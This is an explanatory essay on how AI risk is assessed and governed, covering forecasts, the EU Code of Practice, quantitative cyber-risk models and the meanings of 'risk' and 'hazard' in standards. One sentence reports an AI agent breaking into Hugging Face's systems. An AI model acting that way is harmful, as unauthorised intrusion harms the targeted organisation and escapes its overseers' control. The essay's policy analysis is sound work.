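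Surveys provide probabilities. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

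Experts can be badly wrong about timing. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Panel reports a top score of 88% in 2026, though the two figures may cover slightly different sets of problems. If the sets are similar, AI passed the experts' 2030 mark about four years early, and a government that had planned around their forecast would have had much less time than it expected.

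Economic forecasts vary even more. The Panel's report cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. A large recent survey asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about the United States. The median forecast was 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The Panel's main text describes these figures as AI's contribution to productivity, but a note describes them as productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes.

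Most of the disagreement among the experts in that survey remained when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they had different views about how the economy would absorb the technology. Better tests of AI models would therefore do little to reduce the differences between their forecasts.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they have to rely on weak evidence and may choose measures that fail or do harm. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm they wanted to prevent may already have happened. AI makes this familiar problem worse because the best systems improve within months, while a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect.

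The case for precaution is strongest where a mistake can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall them. Market incentives are another reason to act, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the victims of a harmful product are often people who never bought it. At the launch of the Panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

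The case for waiting is that early rules may target the wrong thing and be hard to change. Some rules, for example, require stricter risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still have the abilities that worried legislators. Restrictions can also delay benefits, such as better medical care, and some of the worrying behaviour seen in laboratories may never occur in real use.

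Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can pass a safety law now or wait two years, when researchers will know whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% or 0.5%. The disaster would cost €200 billion, and the law would halve its chance at a cost of €1 billion a year. If the chance is 2%, the law prevents €2 billion of expected damage a year, for a net gain of €1 billion. If it is 0.5%, the law prevents €0.5 billion a year, for a net loss of €0.5 billion. Over the two years, acting now therefore gains €2 billion if the risk is high and loses €1 billion if it is low. On average, it is worth acting now if the government thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the risk is high.

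That assumes parliament repeals the law as soon as the risk turns out to be low. If repeal takes ten years, the possible loss grows to €5 billion, and acting now makes sense only if the government is more than 71% sure that the risk is high. So people who agree completely about the danger can still disagree about acting early if they have different views about how easily governments repeal bad laws. An expiry date in the law would reduce this disagreement.

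Governments can also choose measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory safety tests, disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce some of these, according to Bengio and colleagues. These measures impose relatively little burden if the risk turns out to be small, and they shorten the wait for better information. The Panel, which also recommends monitoring AI systems after release, calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". This seems right for frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, where regulators can learn from each case. It is less reassuring for a disaster that might happen only once, because there may be no smaller incidents to learn from.

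### Four ways the UN monitors risk

Governments that act on weak evidence need to find out later whether the risk has gone up or down, so assessments have to be comparable from year to year. In September 2025, before the Panel had any members, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University looked at how the UN monitors other dangers. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* presents the four approaches she found:

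| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment by the UN | UN | UN | Climate change (IPCC) | Can miss local conditions |
| National assessments by the UN | UN | UN | Food insecurity | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| National assessments reported to the UN | Each country | Each country, then the UN | Epidemics, nuclear safety | Quality varies, and reports can be late |
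| UN data for countries to analyse | UN | Each country | The World Bank's climate data portal | Provides no common judgement of the risk |

The Panel's method most resembles the global assessment, as Fournier-Tombs expected. The closest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known UN body for assessing scientific evidence. Both gather and assess existing research instead of doing their own, so they depend on what researchers have chosen to study.

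The Panel acknowledges that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich countries and English-language settings, so a global assessment based on it largely describes those places. Exposure to AI also varies a great deal. As Global Observatory points out, a country where few people use AI faces little risk from it, and some governments will accept more risk than others.

National reports could fill some of the gaps. But the Panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so these reports might be especially weak where evidence is already limited. Fournier-Tombs suggests that an observatory, such as those run by the OECD and UNESCO, could instead monitor many countries using the same measures.

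She also urges the Panel to make its first assessment measurable, so that later ones can track progress. The preliminary report contains many figures, but it has no common scale for the risks and no set of indicators that the Panel has committed to repeating. Unless the Panel adds them, readers of the 2027 report will find it hard to tell whether a more worrying conclusion means AI has become more dangerous or the Panel has looked at different evidence.

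## Why a list of harms is not an assessment of overall risk

A government can't work out the overall risk from AI by adding up the 1,725 entries in the MIT repository. Many entries repeat one another, and the entries don't include probabilities or show whether one risk makes another worse. The repository does help people find and name risks.

| | List of harms | Assessment of overall risk |
|---|---|---|
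| Unit of analysis | One kind of harm, or one incident | A whole society or market and the AI it uses |
| Time horizon | Past events, or harms with no date | A stated period, often several years ahead |
| Probability | Usually none | A judgement of how likely each outcome is |
| Interaction | Each entry stands alone | How risks cause or worsen one another |
| Decision it supports | What to test, fix or investigate | Which problems get money, staff and laws first |

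Documents don't always fit neatly into one column. The UN Panel's first report, for instance, is a broad assessment but contains few probabilities. The last row explains most of the other differences. An engineer can fix bias in a CV-sorting program without knowing how it ranks among AI's problems, but that ranking matters a great deal to a finance minister with €50 million to spend on AI safety.

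### Adding up 24 risks

The obvious way to estimate overall risk from a list of harms is to multiply each harm's probability by its severity and add the results. The total is meaningful only if the harms don't overlap and their severities are all on the same scale.

The closest anyone has come to supplying the figures is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT catalogue. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided a total probability of 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts then saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

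The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

The 18 probabilities can't be added to get the overall risk. At 10% each, they would total 180%, which can't be a probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same few events caused most of the catastrophes, that chance might be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so the survey doesn't show which figure is closer.

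The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding up the harms in the two categories would count the weapon's victims twice.

The severity scale has problems too. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a worldwide collapse of democracy, although Saeri and colleagues suggest such a collapse might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The financial threshold is also low for some kinds of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by a fifth for one year, the extra $100 billion would reach the catastrophic level even if nobody died.

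### What a common cause changes

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly this year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. Now suppose all ten run on the same model and fail only when that model fails.

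| | Ten unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hospital's system fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| All ten fail together | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A list would have ten entries of 1% in both cases, and adding them would correctly give 0.1 expected failures. But the sum leaves out how the severity of each entry depends on what is happening to the others. A hospital that fails alone can send its patients to the other nine, but if all ten fail on the same night, the patients have nowhere to go, so each failure does more harm. A shared model is plausible, given how many products can depend on one.

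Expected harm can also hide differences that matter to policymakers. A 1 in 10 chance of harming ten people and a 1 in a million chance of harming a million people both come to one person harmed on average. But a society can treat and compensate ten injured people, while a million injuries at once would overwhelm its hospitals, insurers and courts, and it might not recover.

The small probability is also much harder to check. A regulator can learn from events that happen about every ten years, but an estimate of one in a million has to come from a model of events that nobody has seen. If there is a 1% chance that the estimate is a thousand times too low, the expected number harmed rises from 1 to about 11 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000).

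Political incentives, however, favour preventing the smaller accident. If these are yearly chances, a minister who serves five years has a 41% chance of facing the smaller accident and a 1 in 200,000 chance of facing the larger one, so she may rationally spend everything on preventing the first. Someone who thinks a victim matters equally in either case could also reject the distinction, apart from the practical problems of a big disaster, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

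### Companion chatbots

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, that she is thinking of suicide, and the chatbot encourages her. If a newspaper reports this, the case belongs in an incident database. Investigators can ask which model the app used and why its safeguards failed, and the developer can fix those safeguards.

Suppose a widower of 70 talks to the same app every evening and stops going to his Thursday card game. Nothing goes wrong in any conversation and he says he feels better, so no editor would record an incident. But if 300,000 people do something similar, card games start to close, and people who have never used the app lose companionship too. Users accustomed to a friend that always agrees with them might also slowly come to trust other people less.

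Finding out whether this is happening would take surveys that follow users and similar non-users for years. A single comparison wouldn't be enough, because lonely people are probably more likely to download the app. Bengio and colleagues class threats to human autonomy as systemic risks, along with labour market disruption, rather than as malfunctions or malicious use.

An assessment of overall risk can also miss severe harm to a small group. If the app makes five million users slightly less lonely and does terrible harm to 50 teenagers, the average effect looks good. A government that saw only the average might do nothing, so it needs the incident reports too.

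Experts seem unsure how to rank such slow harms. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "overreliance and unsafe use", the category that covers emotional dependence, came 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. This may be because a scale of deaths and dollars doesn't capture what concerns people about dependence. European officials may look at the subject more closely. On 16 November 2026 an advisory body under the AI Act discussed making AI companions one of its areas of work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

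### A list and a search in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with an open search for others. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which EU law defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

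A company that follows the chapter must always assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

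The company must also search for other risks. It starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider examples such as major accidents, discrimination, public mental health and concentration of power. It lists candidates using incident reports, near misses and other research, then looks at the nature and source of each, including whether it could set off other risks and whether the damage would be hard to reverse. It then decides which candidates are systemic.

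For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, models how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The company then decides, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. If they aren't, it isn't allowed to go ahead until it has reduced them.

This is close to a broad assessment, but it covers only one company's models. The chapter gives no formula for combining the separate risks into an overall one, so each company has to account for overlaps and common causes itself. Nobody combines the results across companies either. If ten companies each accept a 1% chance that their model causes a disaster, and the chances are independent, the public faces a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster, as in the hospital example.

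The search might also miss cases like the widower's. A company could identify dependence on chatbots as a risk to public mental health, then decide that it isn't a systemic risk because much weaker models can also keep a lonely person talking. That seems a plausible reading of the rule that a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that it is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. The 2025 text still appears to be in force, since a Commission study from October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the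 EU GPAI Code of Practice*, uses its original numbering.

The legal duties behind the code apply to companies whether or not they signed it, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement of this listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That suggests officials want companies to look beyond those four risks.

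The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and adds that some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. That same month, an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

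The monitoring could eventually help with slow harms. The AI Office told signatories at a July meeting that data on how people actually use a model can feed into the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Some researchers have tried to replace labels such as "moderate" with figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. It calculates the expected yearly loss from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does.

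As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim €200,000. The expected annual loss is €20 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the loss slightly more than doubles, to about €41 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A test that measured only how often attacks succeed would miss most of this increase.

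The researchers first used case studies and threat reports to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They split each attack into steps that all have to succeed, so they could multiply the steps' probabilities. To estimate the effect of AI, they described tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve them. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They then ran a simulation to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

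The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Surprisingly, it reduced the expected loss from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation in the language models' output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the reduction probably comes from the method. The models' ranges were often narrower than the original ones, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks that raise the average. In the one scenario that both human experts and language models estimated, the experts' estimates of the increase were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

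The calculations also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that the figures are still useful because experts can see which factor they disagree about. That seems right, because if one person calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), aims to make the method work for all four of the EU's specified risks, though it relies on expert judgement because historical data is scarce.

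Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate how much access to a powerful model would be safe. They consider a model that can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without help. No model managed this before 2026, but in tests of two models released that April, one succeeded in two out of ten attempts and the other in six. The researchers start from the estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime and make their own assumptions about how much such a model would add. On these assumptions, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

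The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The true cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the researchers had used the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the same method would have allowed about 45% of public exposure instead of 1.5%. They reasonably treat the FBI figure as far too low, because many victims never report their losses. When they applied the method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any figure. Such models therefore work best for harms that are already common, although governments most need help with harms that are not yet common.

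### Present harms, rare catastrophes and shared causes

Without reliable totals, people disagree about which harms deserve most attention. When the 272 experts picked their top three concerns, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

Some people argue that a focus on extreme risks hides the harm AI is already doing. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made this case in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They warned that defining AI safety mainly in terms of extreme risks would leave all existing systems outside international governance and direct money to speculative problems. Their best argument is that risk depends on where people use a system and doesn't simply grow with its capabilities. For example, the benefit system that stopped the warehouse worker's payments could get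 her evicted even if it were ten years old.

One reply is that extreme risks no longer concern only future systems. Soares reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which nobody had expected. Governments can also regulate both kinds of harm, as the EU does. But the EU can already enforce its rules for the most advanced models, while it has postponed those for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. Davies and Birtwistle's worry about priorities is therefore still partly justified.

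Others argue that lists of present harms miss rare catastrophes. No incident database contains a pandemic started with the help of AI, and a database could record one only after it was too late to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. One reason is that some developers are close to releasing the weights of models with strong scientific abilities, and such models have no effective safeguards against misuse.

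Three years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. By the usual statistical standard, three such years therefore rule out only yearly chances higher than that.

Weak evidence leaves just as much room for exaggeration. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one tournament's definition required 800 million deaths rather than one million. A sensible response is to ask anyone who warns of a catastrophe how it would happen and what evidence would change their mind, rather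 than to ignore the warning because no database contains such a case.

A third view is that present and extreme harms share causes, so governments don't have to choose between them. Davies and Birtwistle themselves argue that testing before release and holding developers accountable would help with many risks. The expert survey partly supports this view. Its five most severe risks include weapons and cyberattacks, but also false information, which harms people every day, and competition between developers, which can make several other risks worse. A company that cuts testing short to beat a rival may miss both its model's bias against older applicants and its ability to design pathogens.

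This works only up to a point. More laboratory tests of the model wouldn't have corrected the warehouse worker's address, and checks on who buys synthetic DNA don't help someone rejected by a CV-sorting program. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues thought that inequality, environmental harm and concentration of power would each still carry a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even after practical, cost-effective measures. The researchers attribute much of this remaining risk to market structure and politics, which technical safeguards on a model can't change.

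The causes that different harms share are still a good guide to what a government should pay for first. Independent testing and incident reporting are worth having whether the greater danger turns out to be biased welfare systems or engineered viruses. Once it has paid for those, a government with limited money has to choose which harms to spend on.

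## How standards fix the meaning of terms, and why "risk" has two meanings

Standards are the usual way to give words such as "risk" and "hazard" the same meaning in every country. The main vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022 by SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. The standards bodies of most European countries have agreed to adopt it. But SC 42 takes years to add a term, and committees that write other standards often borrow their terms from elsewhere. "Risk" has two competing definitions, so a company can manage risk diligently under one and still fall short of a law that relies on the other.

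### How a definition becomes a standard

SC 42 began an amendment to add generative AI and related terms, such as "large language model" and "prompt", to the 2022 vocabulary. *Information technology* (2025), the project record from the German standards body DIN, lists 24 May 2024 as the start date and SC 42's working group on foundational standards as the group responsible. A German engineer who objects to a definition would normally raise the objection in a DIN committee.

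National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The European standards bodies processed it in parallel, so that the same text could become both an international and a European standard. According to the cover, voters should bear in mind that national regulations might one day refer to the draft.

The entries build on one another. A foundation model, for example, is an AI model that people can use for, or easily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. An AI model is a model that forms part of an AI system, and "model" and "AI system" have their own entries. A country that accepts the definition of "foundation model" therefore also accepts the definitions of the other three terms.

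Small differences in wording can change what people count. According to a note in the draft, a foundation model can be part of applications that involve no generative AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study mentioned earlier, counts only generative models. A general model for recognising objects in photographs would be a foundation model for SC 42 but not for that study, so two surveys of "foundation models" could reach different totals and both be correct.

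Other entries in the draft look rough. One defines a token as a unit of content that a model treats as "semantically meaningful", although many tokens are word fragments that mean nothing by themselves. Another describes AI alignment as the effort to make an AI system's use and outcomes match human values and expectations, without specifying whose values.

The national bodies approved the amendment "with comments", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The ISO/IEC project was still at the close-of-voting stage in May 2026, and European publication is planned for 17 March 2027, almost three years after work began. In the meantime, legislators who needed a definition of generative AI had to find one elsewhere. SC 42 started a second ISO/IEC amendment in October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first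 closed.

The 2022 vocabulary has already completed the remaining steps. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), records that CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text unchanged on 26 June 2023. The standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, then had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Slovenia's edition is dated November 2023.

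That duty falls on standards bodies and doesn't oblige a Slovenian company, or the Slovenian parliament, to use the definitions. Committees that write other standards also have a good deal of freedom in choosing definitions. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risk, takes some of its terms from the vocabulary. But CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, doesn't cite the vocabulary for any of its first 33 definitions. Thirteen of them come from the AI Act, and many of the rest from standards on quality management, software testing and medical devices.

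The draft even takes its definition of "AI system" from the act, whose wording builds on the OECD's, rather than from the international AI vocabulary. The drafters made only small changes, such as replacing "may" with "can", because "may" normally expresses permission in a standard. Using the act's definition is sensible, since a company can hardly use a standard to prove that it obeys a law if the two define the product differently. But European engineers may then work with two definitions of an AI system, one from the vocabulary and another from the act.

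### Canada's attempt to coordinate terms

The same term can take on different meanings even within SC 42. Germany and France raised this problem in April 2023, and in August 2024 Canada proposed a process to prevent it (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Canada National Body Contribution*, 2024). Canada argued that SC 42 was adding standards so fast that working groups used terms inconsistently, which confused readers and made the standards harder to use together.

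The proposal singled out ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. Such a standard touches on subjects that have their own specialists and vocabularies, including data quality, functional safety and legal compliance. A safety engineer and a compliance officer can both approve the word "risk" in a draft but mean different things by it.

Canada wanted somebody to check terms at every stage of drafting, from preliminary work to approval. This process would also guide editors, recommend solutions when two projects conflicted, work with other ISO and IEC committees and build shared tools. As an immediate step, Canada asked SC 42 to form a short-term group during its October 2024 meeting near Versailles to discuss how the process might work. It is unclear whether this led to a permanent process.

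The European committee, JTC 21, does have such a group. ETUC describes a "technical coherence forum" that looks for inconsistent terms across projects and undefined words in the requirements. Its members also use specific examples to check whether a provision in one standard leads correctly to the next. JTC 21 is also planning a technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will give an overview of key terms. The report will contain no requirements, so it can show that two standards use a word differently but can't make either committee change it.

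Coordination of this kind works best when definitions differ by accident. If two groups define "training data" differently because neither read the other's draft, a coordinator can probably settle the difference in one meeting. The disagreement over "risk" is harder to settle because each definition suits a different purpose.

### Risk to an organisation and risk to other people

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022) says that its terms apply to the risks organisations face and cover opportunities as well as threats. A bakery that opens a second shop takes a risk in this sense even if the most likely surprise is more customers than it expected.

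In prEN 18228, as in Guide 51, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Damage to property matters only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the draft states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This follows from the design of the AI Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act drew on European product-safety rules. Such rules cover injuries to people, such as scalds from a kettle, but not the manufacturer's profits.

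The two definitions can rank the same fault very differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the city with the welfare-screening system finds two problems. The first is that letters go to old addresses, as the warehouse worker's did, so 20 honest households a year each lose a month's benefit of €900. Five of them never ask for the money back, which saves the city €4,500. Two sue, costing the city €5,000 each, so its net loss is €5,500.

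The other problem is that the scoring service is down for about a month each year. The system normally catches 240 frauds a year, so the city misses about 20 during the outage, which cost it €120,000 at €6,000 each. Honest claimants lose no money, and about 47 of them avoid an unnecessary visit from an investigator.

| | Old addresses | Scoring service down |
|---|---|---|
| Honest households that lose a month's income | 20 | 0 |
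| Yearly cost to the city | €5,500 | €120,000 |
| Rank by effect on the city's budget | 2 | 1 |
| Rank by harm to people | 1 | 2 |

A manager who applies ISO 31000 with the budget as the objective would rate the broken service about 22 times higher than the old addresses. An analyst applying prEN 18228 would start with the addresses and might not record the broken service as a risk. The manager would also count the €4,500 that the city keeps as a gain that offsets part of the loss, whereas the analyst would treat it as money that five households never received.

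The gap can widen when the city acts on its own figures. If it makes complaining so difficult that one household sues instead of two, its yearly loss from old addresses falls from €5,500 to €500, which removes about 90% of the risk by the manager's measure. But the same number of households still lose their income, and one more of them gets no hearing.

The definitions don't have to produce different rankings. Under ISO 31000, the city could adopt a better objective, such as that no honest household loses its income, and the old addresses would then go to the top of the list. A far-sighted manager might put them there even without that objective, since wrongful fraud accusations helped to bring down a Dutch government. But ISO 31000 lets the organisation choose its objectives, while under the AI Act the legislator has already decided that health, safety and fundamental rights come first.

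prEN 18228 requires a provider to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but leaves the acceptable level to the provider, so one might fix the old addresses before selling the system and another might not.

ISO notes that a discipline may need to replace ISO's risk vocabulary with its own, and warns that readers must not misinterpret what risk terms mean in a given standard. Problems arise when someone uses a standard written for one kind of risk as evidence about the other.

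### What this means for ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001

ISO/IEC 23894 belongs to the ISO 31000 family. According to the OECD's entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026), the standard uses the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice about AI where needed. Its annexes list common AI-related objectives and sources of risk, and match the steps of risk management to the stages of a system's life. The standard gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

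This is useful to a company deciding whether to build a product or how much to spend on security. The company may well include fairness or safety among its objectives, and could then find many of the same problems as an analyst using prEN 18228. But following the guidance doesn't by itself show that the product is safe enough for the people it affects.

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable, citing "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the overall aim of the two management systems.

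JTC 21 therefore prepared a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. It also proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, with a comment period from November 2025 to February 2026. A company that follows both could have to work with two meanings of "risk". It could probably use much of the same paperwork for both, since any management system needs records, reviews and named people in charge. But following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee that the company meets Article 17.

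### Two meanings of "hazard"

"Hazard" causes a similar problem when product-safety engineers work with people who track incidents. In product safety, a hazard is a source of harm, such as the welfare model's tendency to treat irregular income as suspicious. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could lead to an incident. The meanings overlap a little, because discovering the model's tendency could count as such a circumstance. Once the tendency causes harm, the OECD term for the event is "incident", but the tendency itself is still a hazard in product safety.

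| What happens | Product safety | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The system suspends a payment, and a clerk restores it before payday | The hazard is still there, and the event caused no harm | An OECD AI hazard |
| The system suspends a payment, and a family can't pay the rent | The hazard is still there, and it has led to harm | An AI incident |

In product safety, a hazard still exists after it has hurt somebody. The OECD's monitor classes an event as either a hazard or an incident. Suppose the welfare system wrongly suspends 12 payments in a year and clerks catch all of them in time. An engineer would list one hazard, while a count using the OECD's definitions would list 12. The next year, the system wrongly suspends 12 more payments, but clerks miss three of them. The engineer would still list one hazard, but the count of OECD AI hazards would fall to nine because the three missed suspensions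 count as incidents.

A minister who reads that AI hazards fell by a quarter might congratulate the city, although three families have lost their income. Engineers would be right to welcome a shorter list of hazards, because fewer things can then hurt people, but a fall in OECD AI hazards is good news only if incidents haven't risen. An office that wants another's list of "hazards" would do better to ask for "sources of harm" or "near misses", whichever it means.

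### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). JTC 21's other standards for the AI Act are further behind.

| Subject | Standard | Position |
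|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German comment period closed in November 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | National comment stage in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | National comment stage in July 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Two separate projects | In December 2025, working drafts expected by early 2026 |

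Nearly all of this is late. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. It hoped to finish the draft by mid-December, but the draft is dated May 2026. JTC 21 also expected to send out CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging and human oversight, in January, but Slovenia's version for comment came out in July. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), needed a thorough rewrite after the Commission found that an earlier version did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts.

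The work is difficult partly because the standards have to fit both the law and one another. Each needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the act. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they worked together.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI standard can skip the final formal vote if the result of the comment stage is positive. They then leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, a critic could point out a bad definition during the comment stage and the standard could still be published with that definition in it.

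Legislators have also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules will apply to uses such as recruitment from December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules until the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates.

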